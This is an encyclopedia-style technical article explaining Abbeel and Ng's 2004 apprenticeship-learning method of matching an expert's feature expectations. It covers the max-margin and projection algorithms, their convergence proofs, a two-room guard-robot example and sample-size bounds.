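# Apprenticeship learning by matching an expert's feature expectations

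## Learning from an expert when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the apprentice or learner, learns a task by watching an expert carry it out. The expert is usually a person but can be an existing controller. The apprentice receives no score. It sees only what the expert does, and it has to perform about as well by a standard that nobody has written down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2004 by the Stanford computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, introduced an approach called feature expectation matching. A designer lists the features that the standard might depend on. The apprentice measures how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time, then searches for a way of acting that accumulates the same amounts.

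### Easy to list, hard to weigh

Abbeel and Ng set the problem in a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of acting over time. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a start distribution and a reward. For a car on a motorway, the state might record the car's lane and the positions of nearby traffic, and the actions might be steering left, steering right and holding course. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. The start distribution gives the chance of each initial state, and the reward assigns a number R(s) to every state s.

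A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state. The value of a policy is the expected total of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, E is the average over all the randomness, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

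When every part of the MDP is specified, standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy, meaning one whose value no other policy exceeds. In practice, the reward is often missing. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. These aims are easy to list, but a reward function must also weigh them against each other, for example by setting how many lane changes are worth one metre of following distance. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. They added that the goal may be as simple as the driver's happiness when stated in English, but an algorithm needs it as a function of the state.

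Engineers therefore tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car in motorway traffic that should let another car merge. A first attempt might give +1 for any action that narrows the difference between the two cars' speeds and −1 for any action that widens it. This reward encourages the cars to match speeds, but it doesn't make the merging car leave a safe gap behind the car ahead and in front of the car that follows, so the designer has to adjust it again.

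Syed, Bowling and Schapire observed in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) that a designer can usually name the quantities on which the reward must depend. For driving, these might be the car's speed, the positions of other cars and the terrain. Demonstrations of good driving are also plentiful. Feature expectation matching needs the quantities and the demonstrations, but the designer doesn't have to specify how much weight each quantity has in the reward.

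### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

By 2004, a designer who had demonstrations but no reward could take two main approaches. The more direct one is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function from the states the expert visited to the actions the expert took in them. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count ALVINN, a driving system that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, among its earliest successes. ALVINN was a neural network with 30 by 32 input units for the camera image, one hidden layer of five units, and 30 output units for steering.

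A cloned policy makes no use of the environment while it learns, which can lead to mistakes later. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how small errors take the policy into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it has little data to guide it and errs again. They give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions missing from the demonstrations. A robot that learned the expert's preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs could plan a sensible route through streets the expert never used.

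Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for it. Much of its appeal is that the learned reward can be reused when conditions change. Arora and Doshi point out that if a car's steering becomes noisier, the old policy may be useless, but the reward still describes what the driver wants.

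The difficulty is that behaviour does not pin the reward down. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and found it to be large, a problem they named degeneracy. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), sets out their test for the case of finitely many states. Label the expert's action in every state as action 1, and let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes that action everywhere. Let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a, let I be the identity matrix, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

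(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every component. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state to someone who follows the expert from there on. Multiplying by P₁ or Pₐ gives the expected value of the next state. The test is therefore that in no state does a single departure from the expert's action lead, on average, to somewhere better.

If R = 0, the left side is zero, so the test holds for every policy and all policies are optimal. A reward that is the same in every state also passes, because each row of P₁ and of Pₐ sums to 1 and the difference cancels. Doubling a reward that passes, or adding two that pass, gives another reward that passes.

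Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward stays unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They find that if the agent also gains something from keeping its actions random (entropy regularization), an observer can work out the reward up to a constant by watching the agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Without such structure the ambiguity remains, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists the all-zero reward among the possible explanations of an expert's behaviour.

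Ng and Russell used heuristics to deal with degeneracy. Among all the rewards that fit the observed policy, their algorithms choose one that separates that policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to break ties, but it does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the expert's own. Abbeel and Ng instead asked what the apprentice needs the reward for. If the apprentice only has to perform about as well as the expert in the same environment, it needs much less information than it would to identify the expert's reward.

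### Features and their discounted totals

Their argument starts from a linear reward, one of the form

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

The features φ₁ to φ_k are functions that the apprentice knows, each with values between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another and 0 otherwise, and a second might equal 1 in the middle lane. The unknown weights w₁ to w_k set the trade-offs between features, and a weight may be negative. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

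Linearity need not restrict the reward, because the designer chooses the features. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, a weighted sum can express any reward, including one that depends on the action, but k, the number of features, then equals the number of pairs. Syed and colleagues, whose weights are positive and sum to 1, treat k as a measure of how much the apprentice knows beforehand. If k = 1, the apprentice knows the reward and faces an ordinary MDP. If there is one feature per state-action pair, it knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others.

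Substituting the linear reward into the definition of value gives

V(π) = E[ w · φ(s₀) + γ w · φ(s₁) + γ² w · φ(s₂) + … ]
= w · E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]
= w · μ(π).

The second line follows because the weights are the same at every step and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The vector μ(π) holds the policy's k feature expectations, each of which is the expected discounted total of one feature. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name a "somewhat misleading" abbreviation, which is somewhat fair because it leaves out both the summing and the discounting.

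The equation V(π) = w · μ(π) separates what the apprentice does not know, the reward weights w, from the feature expectations μ(π), which capture everything about a policy that affects its value. The apprentice can compute μ(π) from the MDP or estimate it by running the policy. It can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. None of this requires knowing the reward. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every linear reward in those features, even if their step-by-step behavior differs.

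The occupancy measure describes behaviour in more detail than feature expectations do. It gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and its entries sum to 1/(1 − γ). The value of the policy is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its pair. Replacing the reward with a feature gives that feature's expectation. The occupancy measure therefore determines the feature expectations, but it cannot in general be recovered from them, because there are usually far fewer features (k) than state-action pairs. The two descriptions coincide when every pair has its own feature.

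The last definition concerns randomness. A mixed policy draws one of several policies at random at the start and follows it to the end. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ with probability 1 − λ, its feature expectations are

λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂),

a point on the straight line between the two originals. Mixing more policies reaches every weighted average of their feature expectations. This is useful to an apprentice that has found policies on either side of the expert and none that sits on top of it.

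### Why a match is enough

Suppose the apprentice has a policy π whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, μ_E, in Euclidean length, the ordinary straight-line distance. Write ‖·‖₂ for that length and ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights. Then, for any w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1,

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The equality is V = w · μ, applied to both policies. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the product w · x is never larger in size than the length of w times the length of x. The second holds because ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. (Square the sum of the absolute weights, and the result contains all the squared weights plus cross terms that cannot be negative.)

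The condition on π does not involve w. A policy that meets it performs within ε of the expert under every permitted weighting, including the true one, so the apprentice never needs to learn w. Algorithms that search for a matching policy do try out weight vectors, but the guarantee does not depend on any of them being right. The guarantee also does not require the expert to be optimal, because the derivation holds for any two policies.

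Failing to recover the expert's true reward does little harm to performance in the same environment, even though recovering it was the original goal of inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi argue that even when the true reward is available for comparison, its distance from a learned reward is a poor measure of success, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant changes the numbers but not the best policy. They prefer to compare the values of the two policies under the true reward, and the inequality bounds the difference between those values.

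The objection is stronger when the apprentice must act in a new environment or under new constraints, a setting that Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*. Rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well may then have different optimal policies, so a further criterion is needed to choose between them. Matching the expert in one environment also does not guarantee a match in another, since the same policy will generally produce different feature totals there.

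### A guard with two rooms

For example, suppose a robot guards a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. Feature 1 measures how well the robot is currently watching room 1, from 0 to 1, and feature 2 does the same for room 2. Multiplying each feature's discounted total by (1 − γ) gives a weighted average over time, which also runs from 0 to 1. The robot's initial walk to its post barely affects this average. With γ = 0.99, a robot that walks for three steps and then stays in room 1 scores 0.97 on feature 1, which is close enough to 1 to round up.

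On that scale, "stay in the corridor" has feature expectations (0, 0), "stay in room 1" has (1, 0), and "stay in room 2" has (0, 1). The expert walks between the rooms on every shift and has (0.5, 0.5). A mixed policy that tosses a fair coin between the corridor and room 1 would have (0.5, 0). The values follow by multiplying with the weights:

| Weights w | Corridor | Room 1 | Room 2 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
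| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, someone in room 2 would rather have privacy. Staying in room 1 beats the expert under two of these weightings, ties under one, and falls short by 0.3 when room 2 matters more. An apprentice that does not know w cannot tell which weighting applies.

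Inferring the reward first would not guarantee a policy as good as the expert's. If the expert's patrol is at least as good as the three simple policies, the two weights must be equal and not negative, but (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0) all meet that condition. Under each of them, staying in room 1 is exactly as good as patrolling, so a planner given any of these rewards could return a policy in which the guard never enters room 2. If the expert was imperfect and the true weights were (0.2, 0.8), that policy would earn 0.2, while the expert's would earn 0.5.

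An apprentice with feature expectations (0.47, 0.52) differs from the expert, at (0.5, 0.5), by 0.03 on one feature and 0.02 on the other, a Euclidean distance of about 0.036. By the inequality, its value is within about 0.036 of the expert's for every permitted w. Under (0.8, 0.2) the apprentice earns 0.48 and the expert 0.5, and under (0.5, −0.5) the apprentice earns −0.025 and the expert 0. The bound is slightly loose because, when the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the largest possible gap equals the largest difference on any single feature, here 0.03. Dividing by (1 − γ) converts these values to unscaled totals. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.03 becomes 3, on a scale where a perfect score at every step would total 100.

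The three simple policies are much farther from the expert, at a distance of about 0.71 each, so an apprentice that starts with any of them has to search for a better policy.

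## The max-margin and projection algorithms of 2004

Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms both run in a loop. Each round finds a reward under which the expert clearly beats every policy found so far, then solves the MDP for that reward and adds the resulting policy to the collection. The loop stops when no permitted reward puts the expert ahead of every policy in the collection by more than a tolerance ε. The algorithms differ in how they choose the reward. The max-margin method solves an optimisation problem over all the policies found so far, while the projection method uses a single formula.

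### The loop, step by step

The loop takes as input the MDP without its reward, the k features, recordings of the expert, and a planner, which is any algorithm that returns an optimal policy for a given reward. The features depend only on the state, so the recordings can be sequences of states without the expert's actions. μ_j denotes the feature expectations of the policy π_j.

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recordings.
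2. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations, μ₀.
3. Find the weight vector w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that makes the smallest of the numbers w · (μ_E − μ_j) as large as possible, where j runs over all the policies found so far. Call the resulting number t, the margin.
4. If t ≤ ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, solve the MDP for the reward w · φ(s), add the optimal policy to the collection, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 3.

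Feature expectations are discounted sums over an infinite future, so finite recordings can only approximate them. Abbeel and Ng cut each trajectory after H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps, when the remaining discounted sum is at most ε for any feature. With γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of 1 on a total that can reach 100, H is about 460. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the number of trajectories, but we treat μ_E as exact for now.

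The number w · (μ_E − μ_j) is the expert's value minus the value of π_j under weights w. Step 3 therefore picks the reward that gives the expert the largest margin over the best earlier policy. The new policy from step 5 is optimal for w, so it does at least as well as the expert under w. Every earlier policy falls short of the expert by at least t under the same weights, so if t is positive, the new policy differs from all of them. An MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the max-margin loop must eventually stop. On its own, this argument gives only a weak bound on the number of iterations, since ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million such policies.

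Step 3 compares the expert with all the earlier policies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, warns that comparing the expert with only the current policy could make the algorithm cycle forever. For the guard robot, the weights that best favour the patrolling expert over "stay in room 1" point in the direction (−0.5, 0.5), and the planner responds with "stay in room 2". If the expert is then compared with "stay in room 2" alone, the weights point in the direction (0.5, −0.5), and the planner returns to "stay in room 1".

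### A quadratic program and a support vector machine

Step 3 is equivalent to the following problem: choose w and t to make t as large as possible, subject to

w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + t for every policy found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

The objective and the comparisons with earlier policies are linear in w and t, but the limit on the length of w involves the squares of the weights. Linear programming therefore cannot solve the problem, although it was enough for a similar step in Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000. Abbeel and Ng use quadratic programming, for which standard solvers exist. Every weight vector that they allow as the true one meets the length limit, so the search covers all of them and some others.

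A solver for support vector machines will also do the job. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two sets of labelled points with a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), placed so that the empty strip around it is as wide as possible. Give the expert's point μ_E the label +1 and every μ_j the label −1. The machine finds the shortest vector v for which some offset b satisfies

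v · μ_E + b ≥ 1 and v · μ_j + b ≤ −1 for every j.

Subtracting one condition from the other gives v · (μ_E − μ_j) ≥ 2. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector w. Under w, the expert leads every policy by at least 2/‖v‖₂, which is also the width of the strip. Minimizing ‖v‖₂ maximizes this lead, so w solves step 3 with t = 2/‖v‖₂.

Arbital's post describes the loop in terms of a classifier and a planner. The classifier learns to tell the expert from every strategy found so far, and the planner searches for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert. The post uses "classifier" as a less loaded term than "reward function", since w need not be the reward that anyone cares about.

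The margin t is also the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far. To see why, let μ̄ be the closest point to μ_E among all weighted averages of the μ_j, and let e = μ_E − μ̄. For any w of length at most 1, the smallest of the leads w · (μ_E − μ_j) is at most their average under the weights that give μ̄. That average is w · e, which is at most ‖e‖₂, so t ≤ ‖e‖₂. The choice w = e/‖e‖₂ reaches this limit. No μ_j lies farther than μ̄ in the direction of e, because a small move from μ̄ towards such a μ_j would end closer to the expert. So under this w the expert leads every policy by at least ‖e‖₂, and t = ‖e‖₂.

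When the loop stops with t ≤ ε, some mixture of its policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. That mixture performs within ε of the expert under every permitted reward, by the inequality for matched feature expectations.

### Two rounds for the guard

In the guard example, the expert patrols two rooms and has feature expectations (0.5, 0.5), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The example assumes that the robot can watch only one room well at a time, so its two feature expectations never add up to more than 1. The loop starts with the policy "stay in the corridor", which has feature expectations (0, 0).

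The expert's lead over the corridor is 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, which reaches its maximum of 0.707, the margin, at w = (0.707, 0.707). Under these weights, staying in room 1, staying in room 2 and patrolling all have a value of 0.707, so the planner must break a tie. Suppose it returns "stay in room 1", whose feature expectations are (1, 0).

In the second round, the expert has to beat both policies. Its lead over the corridor is still 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, and its lead over room 1 is −0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂. Any nonzero w₁ lowers one of these leads, so the best choice is w = (0, 1), with a margin of 0.5. The planner returns "stay in room 2", whose feature expectations are (0, 1).

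After that no reward separates the expert from the collection. Its lead over room 2 is 0.5w₁ − 0.5w₂, exactly the opposite of its lead over room 1, so the smaller of the two is never above zero. The margin is 0 and the loop stops after two calls to the planner. A fair coin toss between room 1 and room 2 has feature expectations (0.5, 0.5) and matches the expert exactly. (A support vector machine has no strip to find here, so a program that uses one should treat a report of inseparable points as the signal to stop.)

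### Choosing a policy from the set, or mixing

The loop returns every policy it has found. For each w of length at most 1, at least one of these policies earns no less than the expert's value minus ε, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. The chosen policy can outperform the expert. For example, if the guard's true weights are (0.2, 0.8), staying in room 2 earns 0.8 and the patrol earns 0.5. The designer must be able to recognise good behaviour, which is easier than writing down a reward but still takes judgement.

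The alternative needs no human judgement. A second quadratic program finds the mixture closest to the expert:

minimise ‖μ_E − Σ λ_j μ_j‖₂, subject to λ_j ≥ 0 and Σ λ_j = 1.

The apprentice then runs the mixed policy with these probabilities. For the guard, the solution gives probability 0 to the corridor and 0.5 to each room. On half of its shifts the robot never leaves room 1 and on the other half it never leaves room 2, so it matches the expert's averages without ever patrolling. (A method from 2008 turns such a mixture into a single stationary policy.)

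The mixture's value stays within ε of the expert's in both directions. Up to that tolerance, the mixture cannot do better than the expert and must reproduce every quirk of the demonstration that the features can measure. Arbital's post says this of the whole framework, but a policy that the designer picks from the set may do better than the expert and need not reproduce those quirks.

A long run may leave dozens of policies, but the designer never needs to examine more than k + 1. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. If a mixture uses more than k + 1 policies, there are numbers c_j, not all zero, with Σ c_j = 0 and Σ c_j μ_j = 0, because these are k + 1 equations in more than k + 1 unknowns. Subtracting the same multiple of c_j from each probability λ_j therefore changes neither the sum of the probabilities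 nor the mixture's feature expectations. The multiple can be increased until one probability reaches zero, which removes that policy, and the step can be repeated until k + 1 remain. The feature expectations of the resulting mixture are still within ε of the expert's. Since the mixture's value is an average of its members' values, at least one member does as well as the mixture, whatever the true weights are.

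The version in Gammelli and colleagues' 2026 textbook stops the loop at the same point but returns only the policy whose feature expectations best match the expert's, along with the last weights. The guarantee doesn't cover that policy, because a small margin ensures only that some mixture of the policies is close to the expert. In the guard's case, the margin is 0 when the loop stops, but each of the three policies is at a distance of 0.707 from the expert.

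### The projection method

The projection method needs no quadratic programming. In place of the whole collection it tracks one point, μ̄, which is always the feature expectations of some mixture of the policies so far. It starts with μ̄₀ = μ₀ and uses the difference between the expert and this point as the next weights:

w = μ_E − μ̄.

These weights usually don't have length 1, but multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. The planner returns a policy with feature expectations μ_i, and the method moves μ̄ along the straight line towards them, stopping at the point of the line closest to the expert:

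μ̄_i = μ̄_{i−1} + λ_i (μ_i − μ̄_{i−1}), where

λ_i = (μ_i − μ̄_{i−1}) · (μ_E − μ̄_{i−1}) / ‖μ_i − μ̄_{i−1}‖₂².

This is the orthogonal projection of μ_E onto the line, which gives the method its name. The quantity t is now the distance ‖μ_E − μ̄_i‖₂, and the loop stops when it is at most ε.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, make the second quadratic program unnecessary by updating the policies' mixing probabilities in each round. They multiply the probability of every earlier policy by 1 − λ_i and add λ_i to that of the new one. The resulting mixed policy has feature expectations of exactly μ̄_i. This works only if λ_i lies between 0 and 1, which is certain when μ_E is exact. When μ_E is a noisy estimate, the formula can give a value outside that range, which they replace with the nearer of 0 and 1. They also identify the projection method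 as a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956.

The guard's run starts like the max-margin run and then goes differently:

| Round | Weights | Policy added | λ | New point | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Corridor | – | (0, 0) | 0.707 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | Room 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | Room 2 | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.224 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | Room 1 | 0.154 | (0.408, 0.338) | 0.186 |
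| 4 | (0.092, 0.162) | Room 2 | 0.115 | (0.361, 0.414) | 0.163 |
| 5 | (0.139, 0.086) | Room 1 | 0.092 | (0.420, 0.376) | 0.148 |

In round 2, for example, the line runs from (0.5, 0) to (0, 1), a step of (−0.5, 1) with squared length 1.25. The dot product of this step and the weights (0, 0.5) is 0.5, so λ = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The new point is (0.5, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.3, 0.4).

From then on the method alternates between adding the policy for room 1 and the policy for room 2, overshooting towards that room each time and gaining less each round. This happens because it started from the corridor policy. An exact match gives that policy a probability of zero, but each update can only multiply the old policies' probabilities by 1 − λ, and λ keeps falling. The corridor policy's probability is 0.3 after round 2 and still 0.2 after round 5.

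The distance after n rounds is roughly 0.35/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The guard needs 49 rounds to come within 0.05 of the expert, and about 1,250 to come within 0.01. After the first two rounds, every round returns a policy that the loop already has. Running the second quadratic program after round 2 would have found the exact match at once, since the collection already holds the same three policies that the max-margin method found.

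This example is unusually hard for the projection method because the expert lies exactly on the edge between two policies and the starting point does not. On the larger problem that Abbeel and Ng tested, the two methods converged at similar speeds.

### Why both methods stop

Abbeel and Ng proved that each method stops after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The O hides a constant factor that doesn't depend on k, γ or ε. The number of states does not appear at all, although it does affect how long the planner takes in each round.

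The proof shows that a single round must shrink the distance to the expert by a certain factor. Let e = μ_E − μ̄ be the difference between the expert and the current point, and let m = μ_new − μ̄ be the difference between the new policy and the current point. All lengths in the proof are Euclidean. The new policy is optimal for the weights e, so it does at least as well as the expert under them, which means

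e · m ≥ e · e = ‖e‖².

After the projection, the squared distance to the expert is ‖e‖² − (e · m)²/‖m‖². Dividing by the old squared distance gives

(new distance / old distance)² = ( ‖m‖² − (e · m)²/‖e‖² ) / ‖m‖².

The bound on the numerator follows from (e · m − ‖e‖²)² ≥ 0. Expanding the square and dividing by ‖e‖² gives (e · m)²/‖e‖² ≥ 2 e · m − ‖e‖². The numerator is therefore at most ‖m‖² − 2 e · m + ‖e‖², which is ‖m − e‖².

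For the denominator, write m as (m − e) + e and expand:

‖m‖² = ‖m − e‖² + ‖e‖² + 2 e · (m − e) ≥ ‖m − e‖² + ‖e‖².

The last term on the left of the inequality is not negative because e · m ≥ ‖e‖². Together, the two bounds give

(new distance / old distance)² ≤ ‖m − e‖² / ( ‖m − e‖² + ‖e‖² ).

The vector m − e runs from the expert's feature expectations to the new policy's. Each of its k entries is at most 1/(1 − γ) in size, so its length is at most √k/(1 − γ). The fraction grows with that length, and putting in the largest possible value yields

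new distance / old distance ≤ √k / √( k + (1 − γ)²‖e‖² ).

The lemma in the 2004 paper has k where this factor has √k, and k² where the factor has k. The printed version is true but weaker, and it would make the number of rounds grow with k² instead of k. The paper's proof of the theorem uses √k. Ambainis and Lim (2025) prove the lemma again with the √k bound in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, as a step towards a quantum version of the loop.

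The projection must also land between the old point and the new policy, or it would not correspond to a mixture. The step λ = e · m/‖m‖² is nonnegative because e · m ≥ ‖e‖². Combining this inequality with Cauchy–Schwarz gives (e · m)² ≤ ‖e‖²‖m‖² ≤ (e · m)‖m‖². Dividing by e · m gives e · m ≤ ‖m‖², so λ is at most 1.

The same factor applies to the max-margin method. Here μ̄ is the mixture of all the policies so far that is closest to the expert, and the weights point along e, as the geometric argument showed. The next round's mixtures include the projected point, so the closest of them is at least as near to the expert as that point is.

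Now count the rounds. No two points in the set of possible feature expectations are more than √k/(1 − γ) apart, so the starting distance is at most that. While the distance is still above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). After i rounds it is therefore no more than

( √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²) )^i · √k/(1 − γ).

Set x = (1 − γ)²ε²/k. Taking logarithms, the distance is at most ε once

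i ≥ ln( √k/((1 − γ)ε) ) / ( ½ ln(1 + x) ).

If x is greater than 1, ε exceeds the largest possible distance and the loop stops immediately. Otherwise ln(1 + x) ≥ x/2, so it is enough to run

i ≥ 4k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · ln( √k/((1 − γ)ε) )

rounds, which is the stated bound. The direction of the inequality for the logarithm matters. Ambainis and Lim use ln(1 + x) ≤ x at this point, which limits the required number of rounds from below when the theorem needs a limit from above. Their conclusion survives for an exact planner once x/2 takes its place.

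For the guard, k = 2 and the tolerance on the 0-to-1 scale is (1 − γ)ε. At a tolerance of 0.05, the formula with ½ ln(1 + x) allows about 5,350 rounds, while the projection method takes 49 and max-margin takes two. The bound is loose because it assumes that every new policy is as far from the expert as the features permit and that every round achieves only the minimum shrinkage for a distance of ε. The 1/ε² term still describes the projection method fairly well here, since the guard's rounds quadruple when the tolerance halves. Zahavy and colleagues later removed the logarithm from the bound for that method.

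### Imperfect planners, unreachable experts and feature scales

The proof relies on e · m ≥ ‖e‖², which holds when the planner returns an optimal policy and the expert's behaviour is one of the policies it can return. In practice, either condition can fail.

Planners for large problems are often approximate. If the planner's policy falls short of the best by up to ε_RL under the weights e, then e · m is only guaranteed to be at least ‖e‖² − ε_RL. This ensures progress only while ‖e‖ > √ε_RL, so Ambainis and Lim require ε ≥ √ε_RL. This is demanding because a match within 0.1 requires a planner accurate to 0.01.

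A learner may also be physically or computationally unable to do what the expert does. Arbital's post describes a hypothetical video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the program cannot learn to. Collecting a star then perfectly distinguishes the human from the program, so the learned weights reward stars. A program that trains on this reward may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human by other means. The post suggests that the human inspect the weights and demonstrate again without collecting stars, so that the program can imitate the demonstration.

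Noise in the estimate of μ_E creates a milder form of the same problem, because an average over a few trajectories may be a vector that no policy can produce. The distance then cannot fall below the gap between the estimate and the nearest achievable point. Abbeel and Ng extend the proof to this case by showing that the algorithm converges to a small ball around the estimate, large enough to include an achievable point.

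Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that the designer must also scale the features correctly, not just choose them. Suppose the guard's designer records attention to room 2 on a scale from 0 to 0.1, which puts the expert at (0.5, 0.05). Starting from the corridor, max-margin adds room 1 and finds that an even mixture of corridor and room 1, at (0.5, 0), is only 0.05 from the expert. With ε = 0.05 it stops, and the guard never visits room 2. The guarantee still holds for rewards whose absolute weights sum to at most 1 on the new scale. But a true weight of 0.8 on room 2 becomes 8 on the new scale, which is well over that limit, and the loss is then 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. With a small enough ε the algorithm would not stop there, but choosing that ε requires knowing how far off the scale is.

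### The last weights need not be the expert's

Abbeel and Ng call step 3 an inverse reinforcement learning step because it resembles a guess at the expert's reward, but they state that the loop does not necessarily recover that reward. In the projection method, the weights are the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the current mixture. A large weight on a feature means the mixture is still short of that feature, either because the expert values it or because of the order in which the loop found its policies.

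In the max-margin run for the guard, the largest margin in the last problem is 0, and any two equal, non-negative weights achieve it, including (0, 0). The projection method with ε = 0.25 stops after round 2, when its weights are (0.2, 0.1). If these are taken as the expert's reward, room 1 is worth twice as much as room 2, and a planner would keep the guard in room 1 permanently. If the true weights are (0.2, 0.8), that policy earns 0.2. The projection method's mixture, at (0.3, 0.4), earns 0.38, which is within the guaranteed 0.25 of the expert's 0.5. One more round would have changed the weights to (0.092, 0.162), which give room 2 the higher reward.

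## The first guarantees and the first experiments

The proof that the 2004 loop stops uses the expert's exact feature expectations, μ_E. In practice, the apprentice has only an estimate, μ̂_E, averaged over m recorded trajectories. A second theorem in Abbeel and Ng's paper gives a number of trajectories large enough for the performance guarantee to hold despite the sampling error.

### How many recordings are enough

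The proof splits the allowed error ε equally between the loop and the estimate μ̂_E. The loop runs until its mixture's feature expectations are within ε/2 of μ̂_E. If μ̂_E is within ε/2 of the expert's true feature expectations μ_E, the mixture's are within ε of μ_E, so its value is within ε of the expert's under every permitted reward.

To see how many recordings bring μ̂_E that close, start with a single feature. Its discounted total in one recording, multiplied by (1 − γ), is a number between 0 and 1, and the recordings are independent of each other. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of m such numbers misses the true mean by more than τ:

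P(error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

The inequality holds for every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, so it applies however the expert behaves. With k features, the chance that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the k separate chances (the union bound), and therefore at most 2k exp(−2τ²m).

The guarantee uses Euclidean distance. If no feature is off by more than ε/(2√k), the k squared errors add up to at most ε²/4, and μ̂_E lies within ε/2 of μ_E. On the 0-to-1 scale the error allowed per feature is therefore τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Requiring 2k exp(−2τ²m) ≤ δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure, and solving for m gives

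m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step totals 10. For an error of ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 12,000 trajectories with ten features and about 166,000 with 100. Halving ε quadruples these numbers, but increasing the confidence by cutting δ to 0.005 raises the first only to about 16,600.

Most of the growth with k comes from the √k in the Euclidean step. In Syed and Schapire's bound for their 2007 game version, k appears only inside the logarithm, and they believe the same analysis covers the projection method.

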